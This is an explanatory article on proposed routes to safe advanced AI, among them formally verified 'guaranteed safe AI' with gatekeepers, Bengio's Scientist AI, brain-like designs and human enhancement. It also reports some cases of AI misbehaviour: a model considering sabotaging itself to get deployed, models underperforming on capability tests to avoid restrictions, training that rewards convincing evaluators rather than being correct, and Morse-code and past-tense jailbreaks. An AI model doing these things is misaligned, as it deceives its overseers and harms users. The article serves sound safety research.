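# Alternative routes to safe advanced AI: provable safety, non-deep-learning designs and human intelligence enhancement on short timelines

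## The proposals and the problem they answer

Alternative routes to safe advanced AI are proposals for getting powerful AI that people can trust without the usual method, in which a company trains an ever larger neural network and then tries to correct its behaviour. Some researchers would build AI systems whose safety they can prove mathematically. Others would build AI from parts that a person can read and understand. A third group would postpone advanced AI and first make humans more intelligent, or run copies of human brains on computers, so that better minds than today's can work on the problem.

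How long these proposals would take matters as much as how safe they are. "Short timelines" means the expectation that AI will outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work within about ten years, and many forecasters now say two or three. A safer design that needs thirty years of research may come too late to replace the less safe one.

### How a neural network comes by its behaviour

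Deep learning means building AI by adjusting the many numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs score well, without anyone writing the rules it follows. The network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every word that might come next. A formula called the loss turns the mistake into a single number, which is large when the network gave the true next word a small probability. For each weight, the program works out how a slight change would affect the loss, and then moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

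new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a later stage, people or automatic checkers score the model's answers, and developers then adjust the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely.

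The finished model holds billions or trillions of weights. Its developers can see every one, but the weights explain very little because the network spreads what it has learned across many neurons. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability, the field that tries to do this, relies on major simplifying assumptions, and its results can be misleading. A model's goals are even harder to find. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a 2025 conference in Singapore, notes that nobody can inspect an AI system's goals directly, and that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have.

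This would matter less if training reliably produced the aims that developers had in mind. It can fail to do so in two ways. First, the score used in training may be a poor measure of what developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong aim even when the score is sound. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent that aims for coins and an agent that aims for a location earn identical scores during training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which one they had.

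Only a new test exposed the difference, and there are far too many possible tests to run them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces can receive about 10^94 different prompts of just twenty pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers can try only a sample, so they miss some failures. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the system's release. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has also got round safety training.

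Sampling also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is now less certain. During an evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its working notes that the task might be a test of alignment, and continued, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Aircraft and nuclear reactors often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure for how reliably an AI system avoids a specific harm.

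### Alignment and proof

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its designers or humanity intend. Song and colleagues observe that most current research works on behavior because the aims are so poorly understood. The fear of losing control motivates this research. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

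Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and some think ordinary methods will do. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple directs a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and wrote one of the best-known plans for AI with proved safety. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. If he is right, the case for a costly alternative is weaker than it looked a few years ago, though 5% is still an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry.

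Formal verification is the main tool that the alternatives borrow from computer science. It means proving mathematically that a system, as described in a formal model, meets a precisely written requirement, called the specification, in every case the model allows. For example, a program might return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, by returning a if a is at least b, and b otherwise. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. With 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need some 10^22 years to test them all. A proof needs only two steps. If a is at least b, the program returns a, which satisfies both conditions. Otherwise b is larger and the program returns b, which also satisfies them.

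The same example also shows that a program can be proved correct against a faulty specification. If the specification had omitted the words "and equal to one of them", a program that ignores its inputs and always returns the largest number the machine can hold would pass, with a valid proof. Engineers therefore separate verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification describes what people needed. Validation is easy for the larger of two numbers, but for "do no serious harm" it is a research problem. The proof's guarantee is total, but only under the assumptions in the formal model.

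### The routes

The proof-based route would extend this kind of assurance from small programs to advanced AI. CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, outlines two plans. In Dalrymple's, from 2022, language models would write a highly realistic simulation of the world, people would define safety constraints on what may happen in it, and an AI would train inside it while formal verification ensured that it never broke them. This plan keeps training but places trust in the verification rather than in the trained system. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro went further in 2023, proposing that every advanced AI be code that carries its own proof and that chips run only proven programs. Plans in which a safety guarantee rests on a mathematical model of the world are called guaranteed safe AI.

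Building AI on principles other than deep learning is a more radical step. Proponents hope that people could explain and steer such systems because they understood the components before assembling them. CeSIA includes in this category Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents, and, more tentatively, the company Conjecture's cognitive emulation (CoEm) proposal. The difficulty is that deep learning became widely used by succeeding at tasks where hand-written rules had failed. One compromise is to let a network learn something and then translate what it learned into verified code. Song and colleagues illustrate the limit of this approach with the example of a physicist, who can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered but cannot program the method by which she recognises her mother.

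The last route starts with human minds. Human intelligence enhancement means raising human problem-solving ability well beyond its present range, by genetic, surgical or other means. Whole brain emulation means running a computer copy of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as the original would. Neither is a design for AI, but both address the same problem as the other routes. Each route replaces training an opaque system and aligning it afterwards with something its supporters think is easier to trust: a proof, a legible mechanism, or a mind with human motives. All of them also have the same few years in which to succeed. Some advocates would combine the human route with a halt in AI development, so that enhanced researchers would have time to solve alignment.

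### Carlsmith's framework

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) provides a framework for comparing these proposals. He separates the problem profile, the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, from the competence profile, the range of such facts that civilisation could cope with. Nobody chooses the problem profile. The chance of avoiding disaster is the sum, over all possible problem profiles, of each profile's probability multiplied by the chance of coping with it. Useful work raises that sum, and a plan meant to ensure safety however hard the problem turns out to be may be a poor use of additional effort.

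His simplified model has two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The frontier has to stay inside the range. Three "security factors" bear on whether it does:

- Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better control of an AI's motives.
- Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie, and forecasts where the next step will put them.
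- Capability restraint means slowing, limiting or halting the development of more powerful AI, so that the frontier does not overrun the range.

Carlsmith compares developing advanced AI to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that finds it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Because several expeditions are in the cave, it is not enough for one of them to be careful.

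Work on any of the factors takes labour, which Carlsmith says could come from future AI systems or enhanced humans as well as from people as they are now. He counts brain emulations as enhanced humans because they would keep human motives. Operators could also copy emulations and run them fast, as they can with AI but not with biological brains. He then describes "waystations", intermediate goals that would make the remaining work easier. They include access to enhanced human labour, a new ability to verify the safety of AI systems formally, and a large advance in transparency, perhaps through a new paradigm of AI development. All the alternative routes therefore appear in his scheme as intermediate steps towards safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human level at any intellectual work) or a decision to forgo some of its benefits.

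Carlsmith doesn't champion any of these proposals. He warns that too much focus on making systems "provably safe" can draw attention away from duller methods that would work. He has deeper doubts about enhanced humans. He argues that people are comfortable with human motives largely because society limits what any one person can do, and that history gives little reason to expect humans to turn down power once they could take it. An enhanced human or a brain emulation with the options of an advanced AI might be dangerous too. He favours a waystation much closer to the mainstream approach, the automated alignment researcher, which is an AI system that does alignment research. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, though he writes in his own name.

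### Three questions for every route

A different design may be no safer if it only exchanges one alignment problem for another. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues, for example, that AI working on the brain's principles would pose its own unsolved alignment problem. Likewise, a valid proof can cover the wrong requirement, and an enhanced researcher can be brilliant but untrustworthy.

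CeSIA judges the safe-by-design plans "far from complete" and notes that they accept a high "alignment tax", the extra expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a sequel from 2026, Carlsmith expects enhancement of biological brains to take more than a decade, including the research, the creation of the enhanced people and their subsequent work. Delay also has a downside, because about 0.75% of the people alive die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. He estimates that, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years of delay, but maybe not for decades.

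Whether AI can speed up a route before AI itself becomes the danger depends largely on what kind of work holds the route back. A proof checker, a small trusted program that confirms each step of a proof, lets people accept proofs from an untrusted AI, although they must still judge whether the specification is the right one. Brain emulation depends on slow physical experiments, and Carlsmith expects it to arrive later than capable automated alignment researchers, even with a great deal of AI help. Biological enhancement has a further limit because enhanced people would still think at the speed of a biological brain, even if AI shortened the research that produced them.

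## Would AI built without deep learning be safer?

Before neural networks became dominant, many AI researchers wrote down by hand what a machine should know and how it should reason. Their programs were poor at most things, but a person could inspect one and find out why it did what it did. Several groups want to make more capable systems that can be understood in this way. Some would drop neural networks altogether, and others would keep one for part of the job. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would keep the network and change what it learns to do.

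### Rules, probabilities and hybrids

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions by applying rules or searching through possibilities. A symbolic delivery planner would hold a list of facts (parcel 7 and the van are at the depot), a list of actions with their conditions and effects (driving to Elm Street requires fuel and puts the van in Elm Street), and a goal (parcel 7 is in Elm Street). The program tries sequences of actions until it finds one that achieves the goal. Anyone can read the plan before the van moves and trace a mistake to a particular fact or rule.

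In a probabilistic program, the programmer describes how the data could have come about, including the role of chance, and an inference algorithm works back from the data to the likely causes. Suppose a machine has a fault on 1% of days, and its warning light turns on on 90% of days with a fault and 5% of days without one. The light then turns on with a fault on 0.9% of all days and without a fault on 4.95%. When the light is on, the probability of a fault is 0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95), or about 15%. Statisticians call this revised probability the Bayesian posterior. A reader who distrusts the answer can dispute any of the three numbers used to calculate it. With thousands of unknowns, however, the exact calculation becomes impractical and programmers have to approximate.

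Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit reasoning. In DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, neural networks proposed moves and evaluated positions, while a hand-written search procedure explored possible sequences of moves. An engineer can list the sequences AlphaGo explored, but explaining why the network rated one position above another is as hard as in any other deep-learning system.

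The argument for safety is that such designs can keep knowledge, goals and planning separate. Researchers had to guess the coin-collecting agent's goal, but the delivery planner's goal is a line of text that an operator can edit without changing the facts about streets. Designers could also leave the goal out and build a system that only answers questions. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has adopted the design principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out.

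### Readable parts and bad goals

A goal that everyone can read may still be the wrong one. Suppose the delivery company tells its planner to make the database show every parcel as delivered by five o'clock, and the planner is able to edit the database. The shortest plan is to change the records without delivering the parcels. Every rule is legible and the planner has no bug. Somebody would notice the problem in a program this small. In a program with millions of facts and actions, people could still read any single line, but they could not foresee what the search would find by combining them, and a stronger search finds more combinations. An explicit goal has the real advantage of removing doubt about which goal a system has, but people still have to state a good one.

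A symbolic system with the breadth of a language model would have to learn most of its knowledge, because nobody has managed to write down everything that a language model picks up from text. The learned rules might not match any concept that people use, and a hybrid that learns them with a neural network would reintroduce the network's opacity. Nobody has shown that any known neurosymbolic design would be safer than a plain neural network of the same ability. But alignment researchers have put little work into the question, so a safer design may exist.

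### Algorithms modelled on the brain

Some neuroscientists and engineers would copy the brain instead. Dileep George and Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005. They think the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses more or less one learning algorithm for vision, movement, language and reasoning. Hawkins expects a machine built on that algorithm to be harmless unless someone makes it harmful. He compares intelligence to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no goals.

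Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that such an algorithm could overtake language models and finds the prospect alarming. People will want AI that invents things and runs projects, which requires trial and error and long-term planning. Byrnes thinks a system will do that work only if something motivates it to. Learning also needs motives, since people get good at mathematics partly by wanting to think about it. Engineers will therefore add motives, and many that sound harmless are dangerous. For example, a machine driven purely by curiosity would have a reason to seize control of its surroundings so that nobody could stop it from doing interesting things.

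Byrnes thinks human kindness depends on innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, below the cortex. Research on the cortex would then bring human-like ability closer without the drives that make people kind. He points to high-functioning sociopaths as proof that competence does not require concern for others. He argues that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would act on whatever drives its designers had managed to give it. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train and run such a system at human level. If so, limits on big data centres would not prevent people from building one.

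The hardware figure rests on contested views about what the brain computes, and other researchers suspect that the cortex works much like today's networks. If they are right, a brain-like design would share the present alignment problem without making it much worse. Either way, copying the cortex would not by itself reproduce human decency, and Hawkins's map would no longer be harmless if someone gave it a motive.

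### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and he does not want to abandon deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They hoped it would be trustworthy enough to help with research and to check the actions of less trustworthy AI.

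In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, he argued that current training gives AI systems hidden goals in two ways. A network that learns to predict human text also learns to imitate human drives, including the drive to survive. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earns a high score, then favours answers for their effects on people. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and nearly the same raw text, but developers would present the text differently and score different things.

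A program would first label almost every sentence as a "communication act": someone wrote on a certain date that the Earth is flat. It would label far fewer statements as facts, including proved theorems, the outputs of computer programs and, with some care, scientific observations. A network called the Predictor would then learn to estimate the probability of one statement given others. Whenever it explains why somebody made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. The best explanation of all the evidence is that flat-Earthers hold a false belief, so the network can learn from their posts without adopting that belief. Users can later put questions in the factual form and get the network's own estimate, whereas an ordinary language model would give them what some person might say.

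Ideally, the Predictor would output the Bayesian posterior for any statement in English, the same sort of number as the 15% for the warning light, but training can only bring it closer to that ideal. Training must also follow a rule called consequence invariance, under which developers may score the network on how well it explains a fixed body of data, but never on what happened after somebody used its answers. The rule addresses an old worry that a question-answering AI that learns to be right as often as possible in the future can gain by making the future easier to predict. Bengio points out that a world without people would be very predictable.

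The Predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before an answer goes out, an ordinary program asks the Predictor how probable a named harm, H, would be with the answer and without it, and computes

Δ = log-odds of H if the answer goes out − log-odds of H if it does not

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the answer would raise the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, Δ is about 2.3. The program withholds any answer whose Δ reaches a threshold that people have chosen.

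In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a formal argument that this design is safe. They call a Predictor dangerous if its use, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. Training might produce one by accident, and their theorem limits the chance:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

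All the Predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped by how well they score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, but the result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either. To show why R should be tiny, the paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that does severe harm to 100 users. To allow this, the guardrail would have to wrongly pass about 100 crucial messages per user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

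The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and they would not be if the network had a hidden goal. A network that was trying to do harm would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so the number of errors is weak evidence that such networks are rare. Bengio and colleagues reply that the required pattern of errors is still a tiny fraction of all possible patterns, and that training contains no signal pointing towards it. This is plausible, but so far it is only an argument. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores, which could prove them wrong.

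The guarantee also depends on H. Bengio and colleagues do not settle whether designers would name the right harm. They concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment on its own. They also do not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

Scientist AI was still mostly a plan when the safety case came out. The paper lists what the labelling program must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and leaves most of the testing to future work. Bengio described two experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models of under about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a large existing model with the new labels and objective. The second approach is much cheaper but gives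 up the mathematical guarantee. A full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and he hopes companies will pay for it once a small version works.

Funding for small versions is now arriving. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, and by April 2026 it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check*). On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will go towards a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Bengio says the work will not take a decade, because it reuses much existing technology. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, mentions critics who fear that it will come too late to matter, since the leading models improve so fast and cost so much to match.

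### Turning a trained network into proved code

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argued for translating what a neural network has learned into verified code. He said that machine learning is good at discovering a method, but that the method should then be moved out of the network, because it is much easier to prove things about ordinary code. He and his co-workers tried this on binary addition, and *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

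1. They train a small network to add two binary numbers. It reads one pair of digits at a time and carries forward a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. A search program looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. They simplify it. Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, so software converts the network to a plainer equivalent, and rounds any weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.
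3. They look for order in the memory. When the researchers plotted 10,000 hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters are equivalent to two binary digits, which turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry.
4. They turn the clusters into rules. Software tabulates which state follows from each state and input, finds the shortest formula that fits the table, and prints it as a program in the language Python.

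The resulting program adds numbers the way children learn to at school. At each position it takes the two incoming digits and the carry, writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. Nobody had given it this method. The researchers then rewrote the program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those never tested. They did this last part by hand, but Tegmark expects AI to take over such work.

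For a broader test, Michaud and colleagues assembled 62 tasks on short lists of numbers. Their software extracted a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples alone and missed 13 of the 32 that the software solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't show how today's language models would do. The method worked for addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and it could not recover the rule for "the largest number so far". In some networks the clusters were slightly blurred, which put wrong entries in the table. Others stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find. Michaud and colleagues say many of the failures were narrow, but they had already excluded every task their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 52% comes from a favourable selection.

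None of the 62 tasks needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers, so the networks were tiny compared with a large language model. Tegmark answers that most of a language model's weights store facts, and only a small remainder holds the algorithms worth proving anything about. If researchers could separate the two, the hard part of the job would be much smaller. He offered this as a prediction, and the addition example does not test it.

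Addition is also unusually easy to specify. Everyone agrees on the right answer for every pair of numbers, so a proof can show that code always gives that answer. But even if software extracted readable code for recognising one's mother from a network, there would be no complete requirement to check the code against.

### Whether anyone would use it

A safe design reduces the danger only if people use it in place of the dangerous one. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, argued that explicit code will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Where explicit code is better, he would happily use it. The remaining tasks would still go to learned systems, and somebody would still have to make those safe. (He has separate doubts about proofs that cover the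 physical world.)

Computer chess supports him. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, for years judged positions by hand-written rules. Its developers added a small neural network to judge positions in 2020 and removed the rules completely in 2024, because the network played better. They kept the explicit search. The network outperformed the rules even though chess, with its exact rules and decades of human analysis, suits hand-written knowledge about as well as any field.

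The loss matters because catastrophic risk depends on the most dangerous system anyone runs. Hospitals and power stations would get better software by buying the safe design, but the threat to the world would be nearly the same if one company kept training an unsafe design for the extra performance.

Bengio hopes to avoid the problem by making the safe system at least as good. LawZero's summary of its safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But that claim is about the Predictor's honesty, and experiments are needed to test whether it would match the best commercial models at useful work. Wiblin asked Bengio why companies were not investing if the design might be more capable. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, which he has since done, and that competition keeps companies focused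 on small improvements to their current recipe. Companies could therefore take a long time to consider even a better design.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a safe tool would stay a tool. He argues that as soon as someone releases a system that only answers questions, somebody else will ask it what a robot should do next, send the answer to the robot, and repeat. In his view, the only difference between a tool and an agent is a "trivial for-loop", a few lines of code that repeat a step.

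Experience partly supports his view. Wiblin remarked in the interview that the language models of a year or two earlier had a great deal of knowledge but were bad at navigating a web page, and that it took much extra training to make them act usefully. Running a knowledgeable system in a loop could therefore produce a rather incompetent agent. But developers did that training because customers wanted agents. Bengio now plans to build an agent that uses the Predictor to identify which action would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He thinks the guarantees can extend to such agents, but the July safety case does not cover them. For now, knowledge and action will stay separate only as long as people choose to keep them separate.

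Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to make that choice. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he defends "Tool AI", or AI that stays under meaningful human control. He worries most about systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and he would ban full combinations of the three, partly by capping their computing power. Developers could still combine several limited systems into a powerful one if people could follow what it was doing and made the important decisions. For systems that act on their own, he wants a guarantee consisting of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

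Banning the unrestricted system would answer the competitiveness argument, because a tool would no longer have to beat it. Aguirre thinks the sacrifice would be smaller than people expect, since we already have biologists and physicists, who mostly need better instruments, though he admits that some cures would come later. The ban is a weaker answer to the for-loop argument, because turning a powerful tool into an agent would still be easy even if it were illegal, and someone would have to detect it. Aguirre says only that tools are "probably, in principle" manageable, and he assumes that they stay close in power to the best systems at the time he wrote.

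Avoiding deep learning also matters less to his plan than it first appears. Keep The Future Human lists AlphaGo and small language models among the less worrying kinds of AI, though both use neural networks. It includes them because AlphaGo can only play Go and small language models do nothing very well.

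## What a mathematical safety guarantee consists of

Aguirre asks for a guarantee that states a probability of failure and gives a reason to believe it. Such guarantees are now ordinary in older branches of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better structural theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the bridges to argue that testing alone is not enough for powerful AI, and describes what a stronger guarantee would contain. The paper's seventeen authors include Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, and it treats their separate plans as members of one family.

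### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose a water company wants an AI system to operate the inlet valve of a storage tank, and an overflow would flood the electricity substation next door.

The world model describes how the tank and its surroundings respond to the system's commands. Without one, a verifier could only prove statements about the commands, for instance that the system never opens the valve more than halfway. But the company cares whether the substation floods, which also depends on pipes, rain and customers.

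The model takes the present state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution is enough when the modeller can estimate the probabilities, such as a 20% chance of rain. The set covers uncertainty that can't be given probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. For example, the company might know only that customers will draw between 50 and 200 litres a minute. The verifier then has to check that the requirement holds for every rate in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an advanced AI.

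The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its next action from everything it has observed. For the tank, the number could be the highest probability of an overflow in the next 24 hours that the model allows. The verifier is an algorithm that computes this number or puts a ceiling on it. The system qualifies if

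φ(π, m) ≤ p

where φ is the specification, π the policy, m the world model and p the risk that people have agreed to accept, ideally after public deliberation.

The formula doesn't restrict how the policy works inside, so π can be a neural network that nobody understands. Tegmark's plan, by contrast, is to translate a network into readable code. Here people would have to understand the world model instead, which may be easier. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a policy that plays chess well is far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues say that only experience in each field will show whether the world model or the policy is easier to make readable.

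Their definition also requires the model to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and to overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. This is plausible for a water tank but much harder for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the effect of the advice depends on countless facts about the patient, and "harm" itself needs a definition. The paper offers one as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient half cured when another would have cured her completely. The doctor harmed her if the default is full health, but not if it is the untreated disease. Somebody has to choose the default, because it cannot be determined mathematically.

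Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 2: machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' own models. 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models that provably agree with the laws of physics. 5: none, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
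| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties. 4: formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
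| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1: improvised tests. 2: a standard set of tests | 3–5: automated tests that search for failures. 6–7: methods that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: the same, with a known margin of error after a finite time. 9: a proved ceiling on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier of grade 8 or higher. Engineers already routinely write grade 3 specifications, such as requiring a drone to stay inside a safe region. Grades can also vary within one system. A designer might model the sensors at grade 5, but nobody can model customers that rigorously.

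### A gatekeeper and one proposed action

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, uses these components in a gatekeeper, which allows an AI system's action only if a verifier has shown that the action meets the specification. At the water company, the gatekeeper could work as follows.

1. The AI system proposes to open the inlet valve by a quarter for ten minutes.
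2. The gatekeeper reads the sensors and sets the world model to the present state of the tank.
3. The verifier looks for a ceiling on the probability that this action will cause an overflow.
4. If the ceiling is below the company's limit, the command goes to the valve. If it is higher, or if the verifier finds none in time, a backup controller takes over.
5. A monitor keeps comparing the sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they drift apart, the proof no longer describes the real tank, and the backup takes over.

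The backup is a simpler controller that does the job less well but has a stronger guarantee in a wider range of situations. It is necessary because switching a system off can itself be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is on a motorway. Dalrymple would also compare each action with inaction, so that the specification limits the probability of an injury that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing.

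A verifier could instead approve the whole policy before deployment, but it would have to cover every situation the policy might face. Checking one action in one situation is a smaller problem, but the verifier has to finish in time for the system to act.

So far the gatekeeper has had a single world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what it could do with several rival theories and no way of telling which is true. Suppose the readings give a 70% probability that the tank's outlet is clear, 25% that it is partly blocked and 5% that the level sensor reads too low. The proposed action would cause an overflow with probability 0.1% in the first case, 3% in the second and 5% in the third. The weighted average is 1.1%, so a company with a limit of 2% would allow the action. The cautious gatekeeper instead uses the worst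 plausible theory, here the partly blocked outlet, and refuses the action because 3% is over the limit.

To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all the likelier ones. With α at 0.1, the faulty sensor drops out, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. Bengio and colleagues proved that the resulting ceiling holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

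α < δ × (the probability of the true theory before any data came in)

If the three theories started out equally likely, an α of 0.1 gives a confidence of only about 70%. For 99%, α has to be below 0.0033. The faulty sensor then counts as plausible and the ceiling rises to 5%, so the extra confidence comes with more refusals. No value of α helps if the real problem is a valve that sticks open and nobody listed that theory.

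They tried the method on a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which any payoff above a set limit caused an explosion. The gatekeeper refused almost everything when α was small, but when α was close to 1 it refused little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that used the weighted average. Small risks also add up over a round, which lasted up to 25 moves. If every move had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in a full round would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. A company that checks one action at a time must therefore set its limit far below the total risk it will accept.

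### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

A proof about a realistic controller might be millions of lines long, too long for people to write or read. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that machines do both. A powerful AI system would write the program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Nobody would have to trust this AI, because a proof checker that it had no part in writing would verify the proof.

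A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program called a checker goes down the list and rejects the proof at the first line that fails. Checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. The whole checker for the proof language Metamath is about 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to understand completely.

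Finding a proof is much harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, nearly all of them nonsense. Splitting the problem into independent parts greatly shrinks the search. If a proof requires 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10^30 combinations to search, but if the choices split into two independent halves of 50, there are only about 2 × 10^15 in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at this kind of search, as it had at Go.

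They divide the task into four parts: discovering a method that works, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they left out, and machines would do the rest. The result is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, which applied it to much simpler properties of programs.

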